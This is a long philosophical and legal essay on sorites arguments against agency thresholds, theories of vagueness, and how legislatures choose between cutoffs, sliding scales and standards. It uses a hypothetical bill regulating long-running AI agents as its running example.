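# Sorites Arguments Against Agency Thresholds, and How Law Draws Lines on Continua

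## Graded agency, vague words and legal cutoffs

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting on the world. Adult humans have it, stones don't, and many things seem to have some of it, including bacteria, dogs and AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. It is hard to find a point where agency begins, and some people conclude that nobody can justify a cutoff. Their reasoning is a sorites argument, named after the Greek *soros*, meaning heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one more grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so by repeating this step we conclude that a million grains are not a heap either.

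Lawmakers face the same difficulty whenever they regulate something that comes in degrees. People grow up and get drunk gradually, and developers train AI models with varying amounts of computing power, but statutes still fix an age, a blood alcohol level or an amount of computation at which legal consequences change. A legislature could likewise create agency-based duties, meaning legal obligations that the people who build or run a system would have because the system has a certain degree of agency.

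### Two series

A scale of agency might run from a thermostat through a bacterium, an insect and a dog to an adult human. The thermostat has one goal, a set temperature, and hardly any choice about how to reach it. The bacterium finds food by sensing its surroundings and moving. A bee can learn where the nectar is. A dog learns from reward and punishment, and an adult human can replace one goal with another in response to a good argument.

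A second row consists of software. It starts with a text predictor, a program that only continues a passage of writing. The next step is a chatbot that can search the web before it answers, followed by a coding agent that works for an hour, reading and changing files, running tests and trying again when they fail. The last is an agent that runs for days with its own budget. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Such an agent would have to decide what to sell, what to pay for and when to change its plan, mostly without asking the user.

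Kolt divides these systems into language models that act as "copilots" and agents that act as "autopilots". The division works well at the ends of the row, but the chatbot with search is hard to classify because it acts only to produce one reply. The usual definition of an AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal with limited human supervision. This does not settle the matter, since both "many" and "limited" come in degrees.

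Four or five well-spaced examples prove very little about continuity, since agency could jump sharply somewhere between the dog and the human. The case for continuity depends on whether the gaps can be filled, and in the software row anyone can fill them. The coding agent can run for sixty-one minutes instead of sixty. The trading agent can have one more dollar to spend, or ask for approval at every tenth purchase instead of every ninth. These adjustments also show that running time, money, tools and supervision all change along the row and can vary independently. One agent might run for a week and be unable to spend a cent, while another empties an account in seconds. How to measure an AI system's agency is therefore a separate problem, but the steps on each of these dimensions can be as small as anyone likes.

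### Whether the first series has a break in it

Biologists and philosophers disagree about the living row. The biologist Michael Levin makes a clear case for continuity in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), where he holds that there is "no bright line" between true cognition and mere physics. His reasons are that evolution got from simple systems to complicated ones by degrees, and that bioengineers can combine parts of any two natural kinds into something in between.

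Levin orders systems by what it takes to change their behaviour, a scale he calls the axis of persuadability. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires rebuilding part of it. A simple self-regulating circuit, such as a thermostat's, needs only a new setpoint, and the person who enters it need not know how the device will reach it. An animal responds to training, and a human being may respond to a reason. The further along the scale a system is, the less anyone has to know about its inner workings to steer it. Levin also warns against placing systems too far along the scale, because crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams does not help anyone predict or control it.

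The continuity view still excludes some things from agency. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) count a thermostat as an agent but not a lump of granite. They require at least persistence (working towards a goal despite difficulties) and plasticity (being able to reach it from different starting points). Others who think agency is graded set a higher minimum. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), ascribes agency to all living organisms and thinks it unhelpful to sort things into agents and non-agents "in an all-or-none fashion".

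The sharpest reply to the gradualists comes from DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) in *Biological agency*. They treat agency as a psychological concept that is useful for explaining humans and possibly some other neurologically complex animals, such as primates. They attribute everything else that looks purposeful in nature to feedback mechanisms shaped by natural selection, and they argue that the word "agency" adds nothing to that explanation. On their view, a trait can evolve gradually without being present to some degree at every earlier stage. Flight in birds evolved gradually, yet nobody finds it useful to say that birds' wingless dinosaur ancestors could also fly, but to a lesser degree.

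They also reject the idea that persistence and plasticity are enough for having a goal. Animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but death is not their goal. Levin and Resnik can answer this objection because they allow talk of goals only where it improves prediction and control, and supposing that an animal is trying to die does not help anyone control it. Levin and Resnik accept that this makes agency depend partly on the observer's tools and skill, but a sceptic will think that concedes too much.

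The point about birds seems right, but it moves the start of the scale, perhaps a long way, without giving it a sharp edge. If flight evolved gradually, there were presumably animals that could partly fly, and no generation contained the first flier. The sceptics' own boundary isn't sharp either. "Humans and possibly primates" leaves the primates in doubt, so even the strictest view in this debate gives no firm answer about some creatures.

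Two other proposals look more like real breaks. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, put one between the thermostat and the bacterium. They argue that any agency a machine appears to have comes from the humans who made it. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a test they call a "guillotine", which separates biological systems that are candidates for having goals from those that are not. A system passes if it could keep itself going and reproduce after being moved elsewhere within its normal surroundings. Most whole organisms pass, as does a honey bee colony. A heart or a single gene fails because it works only in the right place inside something larger.

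The test draws a less sharp line than its name suggests. Many cells can survive on their own for a while, but the long motor neurons of large vertebrates cannot do so for long. Some mobile stretches of DNA can copy themselves only if other stretches nearby supply the enzymes. The result also depends on which surroundings the tester counts as normal, a choice that Bourrat and Barron admit is "to some degree arbitrary". They restrict the test to biology, so it does not cover thermostats or software.

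A lawmaker does not need to settle all of this. Soto and Sonnenschein's break would put the whole software row on the thermostat's side, but a legislator who accepted that would still have a problem, because an agent with $100,000 spends the money whether the goal is its own or its user's. If anything, their view is a reason to place the duties on makers and users. The sceptics' complaint that observers read goals into behaviour also has less force here, because the user has typed the goal in, though the system may then pursue something different, which is one reason for wanting a law. In the plain sense of pursuing goals by acting, agency in the software row is a matter of degree, whoever is right about bacteria.

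### Vague words and the lines people draw through them

A term for a property that comes in degrees can still be precise. Height comes in degrees, but "over 120 centimetres" is precise. "Tall" is vague, meaning the boundaries of its use are blurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives "bald", "old" and "blue" as further examples. The word "agent" also seems vague.

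A fairground ride illustrates the other terms. The operator wants to admit only people who are big enough for the safety bar. "Big enough" is vague. Some toddlers clearly are not big enough, and most adults clearly are. A smallish nine-year-old is a borderline case, because the phrase neither clearly applies to her nor clearly fails to apply. Measuring her again will not help, because the operator already knows her height and the phrase doesn't specify a minimum.

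The phrase also seems to have what philosophers call tolerance, meaning that a small enough difference never changes whether a vague word applies. If one child is big enough, then presumably so is a child one millimetre shorter. The sorites argument relies on tolerance, but most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument has a flaw somewhere, so vague words may not really be tolerant.

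The operator cannot wait for them and sets a cutoff by painting a line on a post at 120 centimetres. In law, a cutoff is a point on a continuum at which legal consequences change. For example, a parking ticket that expires at three o'clock no longer covers a driver who returns at one minute past.

The height rule is meant to admit only riders whom the bar will hold. The operator cannot test that on every visitor, so the rule uses height as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property the rule is really about. The painted line turns away a stocky adult of 118 centimetres whom the bar would hold. Here the rule is over-inclusive, because it covers a case that its purpose does not reach. The line also lets on a thin, wriggling child of 125 centimetres who could slide out, which makes the rule under-inclusive, since it misses a case within its purpose. Most rules that rely on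 a proxy have both faults, and moving the line usually reduces one but increases the other.

### Two senses of "arbitrary"

The parent of a child who measures 119 centimetres will say that a ride's minimum height of 120 centimetres is arbitrary. The operator has no good reason for choosing 120 over 119 or 121, apart from the minor one that round numbers are easy to remember. Such a line is locally arbitrary, meaning that no substantial reason favours its exact position over nearby ones.

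Now suppose the operator of a nearby ride admits only people whose surnames begin with A to M. Surnames have nothing to do with safety bars, so there is no reason to draw a line at M or anywhere else in the alphabet, and the rule is wholly arbitrary.

Everyday speech uses "arbitrary" for both complaints, which causes confusion. Suppose tests show that the ride's safety bar holds nearly everyone over 125 centimetres and fails to hold nearly everyone under 115. Those results give the operator a strong reason to set a minimum height somewhere in that ten-centimetre band, but they don't determine exactly where. A line at 120 is therefore locally arbitrary but well supported. A parent who gets the operator to admit that 119 would have done as well is right about that, but has not shown that the operator should let everybody on. A line at 150 would have a different fault, since the tests would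 show that it was too high.

The distinction also helps with arguments about definitions. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball objects that DiFrisco and Gawne confine agency to psychology "by definitional fiat, where no logic demands it". This charges them with drawing a wholly arbitrary line, and as it stands the charge fails, because they have a reason for the restriction. Investigators can ask a person what she is trying to do, but they cannot ask a stem cell. Ball makes a much better objection elsewhere in the reply, where he challenges that reason by pointing out that researchers can study the decision-making circuits in a fox's brain although the fox reports nothing. To show that a line is wholly arbitrary, a critic has to rebut each reason its defenders offer, which takes longer than pointing to a neighbouring case.

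A legislature might want companies to register their AI agents, keep records of what the agents do, and name a person who can stop them. Nobody thinks a text predictor needs all that, but leaving an agent alone for days with $100,000 and no one answerable for it looks reckless. The duties should begin somewhere between the two, and the bill's drafters might apply them to agents that can run for twenty-four hours without human approval.

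A critic replies that an agent which runs for twenty-three hours and fifty-nine minutes is no less an agent and no less of a risk. The same is true of one that runs for a minute less, and so on. This objection applies to any number the drafters choose, so the critic concludes that every number is indefensible and the bill should not use one. The drafters ought to concede that twenty-four hours is locally arbitrary. But the critic's conclusion is that no reason supports any line of this kind, which would defeat every agency-based duty that starts at a number. Before they argue about which number to write, the drafters need to know whether local arbitrariness implies that no such line can be justified.

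## Testing the argument that no cutoff for agency can be justified

The critic of the twenty-four-hour bill uses a sorites argument and then draws a legal conclusion from it. The two parts go wrong in different places, so it helps to separate them. The part about agency has two premises:

1. The first system in the series is not an agent.
2. If a system in the series is not an agent, then the next one is not an agent either.
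3. Therefore no system in the series is an agent.

A sorites series can start with a program that answers one question and stops, with no money to spend, and end with a trading program that runs for seven days on a budget of $100,000. The running time first grows to seven days in 10,080 steps of one minute, and then the budget grows to $100,000 in 100,000 steps of one dollar. Each step looks too small to turn a non-agent into an agent, but if none of them does, the trading program is not an agent either.

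The argument also works in reverse. The trading program is an agent, and taking away one dollar or one minute never seems to change that, so the program that answers one question is an agent too. If the series continued down through thermostats to stones, the same reasoning would make everything an agent. Anyone who uses the forward argument to show that no AI system is an agent has to explain why the reverse argument, with steps of the same size, doesn't show that they all are.

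The legal version takes over the idea that no single step separates agents from non-agents, which would mean that no cutoff marks a natural boundary. It then adds two premises:

4. A cutoff that marks no natural boundary is arbitrary.
5. Arbitrary cutoffs are unjustified.
6. Therefore no cutoff for agency is justified.

Sorites reasoning would undermine much existing law. Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, adapts an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. A new tyre is not bald, and no tyre becomes bald by losing one molecule of rubber, so no tyre is ever bald and nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tyres. People do break that rule, so the reasoning must contain a mistake. It is less clear what the mistake is, or whether agency is enough like baldness for the argument about agency to make the same one.

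### Whether agency fits the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for a sorites argument. The cases must form a series ordered along a dimension that determines whether a word applies, as height does for "tall". Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly. The word must clearly apply at one end of the series and clearly not apply at the other.

The claim that some things are agents looks safe. *A Chance for Attributable Agency* allows for borderline cases but calls it "outrageous" to suppose that nobody is ever right to attribute agency to anything. The claim that some things are not agents is less secure, because Levin thinks a kind of goal-directedness runs through all of physics and may not find "everything is an agent" absurd. But even Levin leaves out some things, such as a thermos flask. It does not know whether to keep its contents hot or cold, since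 no theory of what it knows would predict its behaviour better than ordinary thermodynamics does. *Cognition spaces* (2026) records a related worry that a very permissive definition of cognition covers anything that responds to its surroundings and so becomes trivial. A lawmaker can avoid this dispute by changing the phrase. "Has enough agency that someone should keep records of what it does" clearly does not apply to the program that answers one question, even if that program has a trace of agency.

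Software is easy to change in small steps, but a small change in a setting may not produce a small change in agency. One extra dollar might let a program afford its first purchase. Levin expects evolution, though continuous, to include transitions at which new abilities build up quickly. If the series contained a real jump, premise 2 would fail there for an ordinary reason, and the drafters would have a good place for their line. But the critic can usually repair the series by adding cases in between, such as a program that can afford the purchase only on days when the price is low.

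Levin's own series has a different weakness. It runs from a human brain with some electronics attached (95% human and 5% robotic) to a robot with some cultured human brain cells on board (5% human and 95% robotic). Engineers could in principle build any mixture in between, and Levin concludes that no percentage marks a cutoff. But Levin also holds that it makes no difference what a mind is made of. If so, the percentage of living cells does not determine how much agency a system has, and both ends of the series could be agents to the same degree. It is a good sorites series for "biological", but it challenges a cutoff for "agent" only for people who think real goals are limited to living things.

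A single ordering is the hardest condition to meet. Levin says the degree of a system's cognition is "not a single parameter" but shorthand for the size and shape of many capacities. If two reddish patches differ in both hue and brightness, there may be no answer as to which is redder. Similarly, there may be no way to rank an agent that runs for a week without money against one that empties an account in seconds. Some uses of "dimension" do not involve ranking. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) mainly sorts agency into kinds, distinguishing legal from moral, individual from collective, and human from non-human.

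The series of minutes and dollars can be built even if agency has no overall ranking. A sorites argument that had to line up every system from the least agency to the most would then fail, but the critic needs only one path along which each system ranks above the one before it. Each system can be written as a pair (*t*, *m*), where *t* is its running time in minutes and *m* is its budget in dollars. One system ranks above another if it is higher on at least one number and lower on neither. Under this rule, (10,080, 0) and (1, 100,000) have no ranking relative to each other. But the series goes from (0, 0) to (10,080, 0) and then to (10,080, 100,000), and each step raises one number without lowering the other, so every system ranks above the one before it. Many such paths exist, and adding numbers for tools or supervision would not remove them.

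Silk makes the general point in a note comparing two jobs, one with better pay and the other with shorter hours. There may be no answer as to which job is better, but that alone does not make "better" vague in the way that produces sorites arguments. Agency has several dimensions and is also vague, and these are separate problems. The extra dimensions do affect what a cutoff covers. A bill whose only threshold is twenty-four hours would miss a program that spends $100,000 in twenty-three, so the drafters will have to decide how to combine time and money in one legal test.

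### What is wrong with premise 2

A few philosophers accept the conclusion. In 1979 Unger and Wheeler each proposed that words such as "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. If "agent" also applied to nothing, human beings would not be agents either, and this would not stop the trading program from spending its $100,000.

Most others place the flaw in premise 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* credits the logician George Boolos with a short argument that it is false. Applied step by step, premise 2 implies that if the one-question program is not an agent, then neither is the seven-day trading program with $100,000. Nobody who thinks the endpoints are clear can believe that. People may miss this because they hear premise 2 as a loose generalisation like "people have ten toes", which allows occasional exceptions, whereas the sorites argument works only if premise 2 has no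 exceptions.

Denying premise 2 is also hard to believe. In standard logic, if premise 2 is false, at least one step turns a non-agent into an agent. There must then be a last non-agent, and the next case, with just one more minute or one more dollar, is an agent. Philosophers call the argument from clear endpoints to this conclusion the line-drawing form of the sorites. The main theories of vagueness try to explain how premise 2 can fail to be true and why people still find it so convincing.

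Epistemicists accept that a gradual series from non-agents to agents has a last non-agent. Williamson, their best-known defender, holds that removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap, and that we can never know which grain it is. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright 1995) describes the view as holding that vagueness is simply ignorance. To explain the ignorance, Williamson starts from the idea that the way people use a word fixes its boundary. Nobody can survey all that use, and slightly different use would have put the boundary somewhere else, so a person who classifies a borderline case correctly does so by luck.

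The main objection is that nobody can say how millions of careless uses of "agent" could determine an exact minute. Nicholas Smith, in a 2008 book on vagueness, adds that people cannot even guess that baldness ends at the 400th hair, which would be odd if it did end at a particular hair. Epistemicists reply that someone who bets against each hair in turn being the boundary must lose one of the bets, or else nobody would ever stop being bald. This reply assumes that there is an exact boundary, so it is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

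Epistemicism suggests that a lawmaker's job is to discover a hidden line, but it also implies that nobody will find it. It is also unclear why a legislature would want to find it. If English speakers began to use "agent" more loosely next year, the line would move without any change in how risky the trading program is.

Supervaluationists think the meaning of a vague word is incomplete. In the classic statement of this view, *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) invents a word, "nice", for numbers. Numbers above fifteen are nice, numbers below thirteen are not, and the definition leaves fourteen open. The definition could be completed in more than one way without contradiction. Fine counts a sentence as true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words precise. "Fourteen is nice" is then neither true nor false. Premise 2 is false, because every way of making "agent" precise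 puts a last non-agent somewhere in the series, though in different places.

It follows that "there is a last non-agent" is true, although "this is the last non-agent" is not true of any particular system. Many people find that hard to distinguish from a sharp boundary, or hard to understand at all. Fine answered in 1975 that a sharp boundary would require a particular system to be the last non-agent, though he later looked for a different theory.

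Under supervaluationism, the lawmaker only has to choose among permissible lines. The ordinary meaning of "agent" would rule out a definition that included the one-question program or excluded the seven-day trader, but would allow many lines between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness notes that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. It adds that if she says she is using the word in a special sense, she no longer has to defend eighteen as a fact about childhood. Statutes announce a special sense whenever they begin a definition with "in this Act". Critics of such a definition have to show that it is clumsy, departs too far from clear cases, or serves its purpose badly.

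Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for complete falsehood to 1 for complete truth. Suppose "this is not an agent" is true to degree 1 for the first system and 0 for the last, falling evenly in between. On a common rule, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if … then" sentence whose second half is less true than its first falls short of complete truth by the difference. Each step in the series is then true to degree 1 − 1/110,080, or about 0.99999. Nobody would notice so small an error in one step, but 110,080 of them add up to a completely false conclusion. Most degree theorists therefore say that the steps are not quite true, though a few fault the logic that chains them together.

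The theory that truth comes in degrees explains very well why premise 2 is tempting. The usual objection is that it replaces one suspicious line with many, since someone must now explain why a system is an agent to degree 0.41 and not 0.42. Mark Sainsbury said of this move that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The numbers also rank all systems on one scale, which may be impossible for a property with several dimensions, such as agency. Smith, who defends degrees of truth, softens the first problem by allowing each vague word more than one acceptable interpretation.

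A lawmaker who prefers degrees to a cutoff might make duties grow with agency, for example by requiring more frequent checks on a program with twice the budget. This suits some duties better than others, because a program can't be partly registered. The lawmaker would also need to argue that the degree to which "this program is an agent" is true should determine how much duty the law imposes.

Contextualists look at what people do when they go through a series. Suppose a legislative committee asks an expert witness about all 110,080 steps in order, which philosophers call a forced march. She keeps saying "not an agent" until, perhaps in the third day of running time, she switches to "agent". Diana Raffman suggested in 1994 that when the witness switches, she also becomes disposed to call the previous few systems agents, although she has just denied that they are. She therefore never classifies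 two neighbours differently while considering both. Premise 2 seems true because it is true of any pair that people consider together, but it fails for the series as a whole because their standard shifts as they go through it.

Critics object that this explains what witnesses say, whereas the puzzle was about the systems, whose running times do not depend on testimony. In a 2014 book, Raffman proposed a different theory, in which a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even in a single context. One competent speaker going down through the ages of ballerinas may stop saying "old" at 33, and another at 32. Premise 2 is false for each of them, because each stops somewhere, but neither is mistaken in stopping at a different age from the other.

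A statute is supposed to have the authority to set a cutoff. Raffman argues in *Vagueness in Law* (2016) that courts have trouble with nearly identical cases because they must make sharp decisions about things that vary continuously. Ordinary speakers can let their use of a word drift as they go along, but a court that let its standard drift from one defendant to the next would be treating them unfairly.

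Legal theorists disagree about how much the choice between theories of vagueness matters. Scott Soames uses the rule "no vehicles in the park", which might aim to reduce pollution or crowding. A skateboard adds to crowding but not to pollution, so a judge might reasonably ban it if the rule aims to reduce crowding and allow it if the rule aims to reduce pollution. Soames thinks epistemicists cannot explain this, because they hold that the meaning of "vehicle" already determines whether a skateboard is one. Silk replies that the lawmakers' purpose may be one of the facts about use that fix the boundary of "vehicle", which would give a judge good reason to consult it. Silk shows more generally that each theory of vagueness is compatible with very different views about how judges should decide borderline cases. This seems right, and it helps anyone drafting a bill. The four theories disagree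 about why premise 2 fails, or whether the logic fails instead, but they all reject the argument.

### Why a "borderline" class does not help

A law that gives non-agents no duties, borderline systems light duties, and agents full duties would still face the problem, because the edge of the borderline class is as hard to find as the original line. Twilight comes between day and night, but nobody can say to the second when it starts. Fine gives the example of Herbert, who is a borderline case of baldness, and James, who has slightly fewer hairs and may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Because of this higher-order vagueness, each new class adds another line for critics to challenge.

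Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, and note that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Its defenders answer that people seldom say "a million million" either. *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings* (Bobzien 2013) argues that those who find the idea incoherent have confused it with a different sort of borderline borderline case. Even if the sceptics are right, the drafter gains little, because a borderline class with sharp edges would have two of them, and someone would still have to decide where they are. An intermediate class may still be good policy, because imposing duties in two stages makes less depend on either line.

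### Differences without boundaries

Two things can be different even if there is no sharp boundary between them, and assuming otherwise is often called the continuum fallacy. For example, the summit of Everest is different from the valley floor, even though someone could walk from one to the other a millimetre at a time without finding the place where the mountain ends.

People commit the fallacy about agency in both directions. Some argue that because no line separates a text predictor from a trading agent, calling the second an agent is only a manner of speaking. Others argue that because no line separates a thermostat from a person, the thermostat must want things as a person does. Levin mostly avoids the fallacy by asking how much cognition a system has and of what kind. He also says that it is impossible to say whether a hybrid is an agent. That may well be true, but it doesn't make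 the cases at either end of the series any less clear.

Anyone who says that agency comes in degrees accepts that some systems have more of it than others. The critic of the bill needs those degrees to build the series, so the critic cannot then treat everything in it as the same.

### Where the legal version fails

The theories above don't answer the critic's complaint about the number. "Twenty-four hours" is not vague, and someone could accept any of them and still say that nothing about agency favours that cutoff over twenty-three hours and fifty-nine minutes. The drafters still need a reply to premises 4 and 5.

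Premises 4 and 5 are both plausible only if "arbitrary" changes meaning between them, and that change makes the argument invalid. If the word means locally arbitrary, premise 4 is true but premise 5 is false, as the fairground ride's height rule shows. If it means wholly arbitrary, premise 5 is much more plausible (though lotteries are an exception), but premise 4 is false, because good reasons can support drawing a line in a certain region whether or not there is a natural boundary there.

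A number can seem arbitrary even when it marks a natural boundary. Fine compares the sorites with a camel carrying straw. Some number of straws will break the camel's back, but the exact number would still seem arbitrary to a person who heard it. Nor would a natural boundary justify a legal one by itself. If biologists proved that goals begin with the first living cell, that would not justify a registration requirement that covered bacteria.

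The critic has a better objection than arbitrariness, which is that the law ought to treat like cases alike, and two programs that differ by a minute are nearly identical. Asgeirsson discusses a version of this objection from Endicott in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*. In Endicott's example, the law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time", and in a series of otherwise identical defendants, each has waited one day longer than the last. One day never seems to make a delay unreasonable, yet at some point in the series the courts must try one defendant and release the next.

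That is a real drawback, and the defendant on the wrong side of the cutoff has a grievance. But Endicott's rule contains no number, so the critic cannot avoid the drawback by replacing "twenty-four hours" with a phrase such as "substantial autonomy". Endicott adds that a precise rule can also be arbitrary if it departs from the reasons for having the law. The critic could treat all neighbouring cases equally by imposing no duty at all, or by imposing the full duty on every piece of software, but either policy would treat the one-question program and the $100,000 trader alike despite their differences. Duties that increase gradually might work better, at least where the duty can vary by degree.

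A critic may make another sorites argument, this time about cutoffs. A cutoff at zero minutes would be unjustified, because it would cover every program that answers a question. If a cutoff at some number of minutes is unjustified, the critic argues, surely one a minute later is too, so no cutoff is justified. This argument has the same structure and the same fault as the one about agents. The same reasoning could also support the opposite conclusion, since someone who starts from a well-supported cutoff at twenty-four hours could add a minute at a time to justify one at a hundred years.

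Asgeirsson notes a similar problem with slippery-slope arguments, such as the claim that permitting abortion soon after conception means permitting it just before birth. These arguments fail if they rely only on small steps. They also need evidence of what people are likely to do after accepting the earlier step. An opponent of the bill could reasonably argue that a legislature that starts at twenty-four hours will move to twenty-four minutes within a few years, but would have to support that prediction with evidence of legislatures' past behavior.

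The critic is still right about the exact point. Further study of agency might show that the risk rises steeply over some range, but it will probably not identify an exact minute for the cutoff. If the drafters want a number, they will have to choose one and justify it without claiming that the facts about agency had already settled it. They could also decide that this duty should not depend on a number.

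## Choosing between a cutoff, a sliding scale and a case-by-case standard

The bill on AI agents could take three main forms. It could keep its cutoff, so that an operator's duties begin when an agent can run for twenty-four hours without approval. It could use a sliding scale, so that the duties increase gradually with the time an agent can run without approval. Or it could set a standard such as "substantial autonomy" and leave a regulator or a court to decide which agents meet it.

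A standard leaves whoever applies the law to draw the line, as the example of prosecution "within a reasonable time" showed. So drafters have to decide both how the legal consequence should change as the facts change and how much of the law's content to settle in advance.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, the law professor Adam Kolber (2016) compares a smooth relationship to a dimmer switch, where turning the knob slightly makes the room slightly brighter. A law is smooth if the consequence changes gradually with the facts, and bumpy if a small change in the facts sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes has none. For example, some American jurisdictions increase the punishment for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. A dealer at 999 feet gets the same increase as one at the school gate, while a dealer at 1,001 feet gets none.

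Lawmakers can sometimes replace a cutoff with a sliding scale. Many jurisdictions used to deny all compensation to accident victims whose own carelessness had contributed even slightly to their injuries. Most have since adopted some form of comparative negligence, which reduces the award according to the victim's share of the fault (Kolber 2021, *Line Drawing in the Dark*). A victim with a $100,000 injury who was 5% at fault would have received nothing under the old rule but would receive $95,000 under pure comparative negligence.

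Kolber's main practical argument for smooth laws is that a misplaced line does less damage under them. Suppose an inspection charge should start at twenty-four hours, but the drafters mistakenly start it at twenty. If the charge is a flat $10,000, the operator of a twenty-two-hour agent pays $10,000 instead of nothing. If the charge is $100 for each hour past the starting point, that operator pays $200 instead of nothing, and no operator overpays by more than $400.

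The sliding charge does spread the mistake more widely. It overcharges every operator above twenty-four hours by $400, whereas the flat charge is correct for all of them. With ten agents in the four-hour gap and a thousand above it, the flat charge overcharges by $100,000 in total and the sliding charge by over $400,000. Kolber's point still holds, because it concerns how badly a mistake can hurt any one person. It matters most when the consequence is severe, and most of his examples come from criminal law.

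### Drawing lines in the dark

Kolber also worries about "line drawing in the dark", where people have to find a line without knowing what it is for. He imagines a hundred women standing in order of height, and people who have to say where the tall ones begin. One might choose the tallest 10% and another the tallest 40%. Neither is mistaken, because nobody has told them whether "tall" means tall enough to reach a certain shelf or to play professional basketball.

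Jurors in homicide trials often have to decide where on a continuum a defendant's conduct falls. In many American jurisdictions, recklessly causing a death is manslaughter, but extreme recklessness makes it murder. A driver slightly over the alcohol limit who fails to stop completely and kills a pedestrian might be charged with manslaughter, while one at three times the limit who kills someone while speeding the wrong way down a road might be charged with murder. Recklessness varies continuously between these cases, and telling jurors that murder requires "extreme indifference to the value of human life" doesn't help them much to find the line.

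Courts usually do not tell jurors what sentence goes with each verdict. Kolber thinks this information would give the line between verdicts a meaning. If jurors knew that manslaughter carried up to ten years and murder at least eleven, they could ask whether this driver deserved more than ten. The traditional objection is that sentencing is the judge's job, and that jurors who know the sentence might refuse to convict a defendant the prosecution has proved guilty. Kolber replies that even if this division of labour works in typical cases, it gives jurors too little information when they must choose a point on a continuum.

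Judges do not always use the information they have. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the defendant had offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine. "Using" such a weapon in a drug crime carried a minimum sentence of thirty years, and the Supreme Court held that trading it counted as using it. Kolber criticizes the Court for relying on the ordinary meaning of "using" without asking whether the trade was bad enough to deserve thirty years. A judge who is free to choose the sentence can soften this kind of mistake, but a high minimum prevents that. Without such a minimum, for example, a judge could give eleven years for a killing that should have counted as manslaughter and received ten.

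The drafters of the AI bill would have little basis for defining "substantial autonomy" before deciding what legal consequences follow from it. The term could sensibly cover a coding agent that works for an hour if the operator only has to keep a log, but it probably shouldn't if the operator needs a licence that takes a year to get. Borrowing a definition from another law is also risky, because that law may attach different consequences to it. Kolber imagines two states, one where murder sentences start at eleven years and another where they start at fifteen. A killing that deserves twelve years would be murder in the first state and manslaughter in the second, so neither state's courts can safely copy the other's decisions about what counts as murder.

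### What cutoffs do well

A cutoff lets people know in advance whether a duty applies to them. An engineer who sets an agent to stop after twenty-three hours can be sure that the twenty-four-hour duty does not apply. Under a standard such as "substantial autonomy", she would need a lawyer's opinion, which might be wrong. A published formula also gives notice, so this is an argument against standards more than against sliding scales.

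Cutoffs are also easy to enforce. American police officers can arrest someone in public without a warrant if they have good grounds to believe the person has committed a felony. Kolber points out that "felony" now covers many offences that were once misdemeanours, so the label is a poor guide to how serious a crime is. He still finds it hard to think of a better line, because officers need one they can apply easily.

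Another reason for crude rules, according to the economist David Friedman, is that they are hard to fudge. An accountant who thinks a company has a 40% chance of losing a million-dollar lawsuit mentions the suit in a footnote. If the chance is 60%, the accountant records the full million as a liability. Recording $400,000 or $600,000 would be more accurate, but accountants work for managers who may want flattering accounts, and a simple rule gives them less room to produce them. Cutoffs are useful for the same reason where officials might play favourites. A regulator who can set any charge between zero and $10,000 can help a friend by an amount too small for anyone to notice.

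Operators can exploit a cutoff more easily than officials can bend it, because an operator may avoid the whole duty by stopping an agent one minute early. Under a sliding scale, doing so reduces the charge by only one minute's worth.

Finally, some decisions cannot be made by degrees. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, accepts that criminal law should ideally be smoother but finds serious obstacles. One is the divide between prison and every other punishment, since even a short sentence means prison. Another is the lasting stigma of a conviction. Registration is also all-or-nothing.

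Lawmakers may overestimate how many consequences have to be all or nothing. American tax law lets donors deduct either all of a charitable gift or none of it, which can seem natural until someone suggests an alternative. The *Introduction* to a 2021 journal issue on legal discontinuity describes a proposal by Eric Kades to make most gifts partly deductible, depending on how charitable they are. Even when a duty can't be divided, the chance of having to meet it can vary. A regulator can't carry out half a surprise audit, but it could audit 5% of short-running agents and 50% of long-running ones. Most people would accept using chance this way to decide who is audited, but not who goes to prison.

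### When cases will not line up

A sliding scale works only if someone can place each case on it. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, argue that this is generally impossible for the disputed cases in the middle. They imagine a committee with about six jobs to fill and a hundred candidates. The members all accept three candidates, all reject ninety and disagree about the other seven. The committee can easily defend hiring only the three everybody accepts, or hiring those three and the seven disputed candidates, since everybody rejects the rest. To hire six, it would have to rank the seven, and different reasonable ways of combining the members' opinions would produce different rankings.

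Katz and Sandroni find the same problem in legal concepts that have several ingredients. They take an example from Endicott, who compares a thousand people scattered around Hyde Park with six people huddled together, shouting angrily, outside a government building. Both groups might be borderline crowds. Adding a seventh shouter makes the smaller group more of a crowd than it was, but not necessarily more of a crowd than the thousand in the park.

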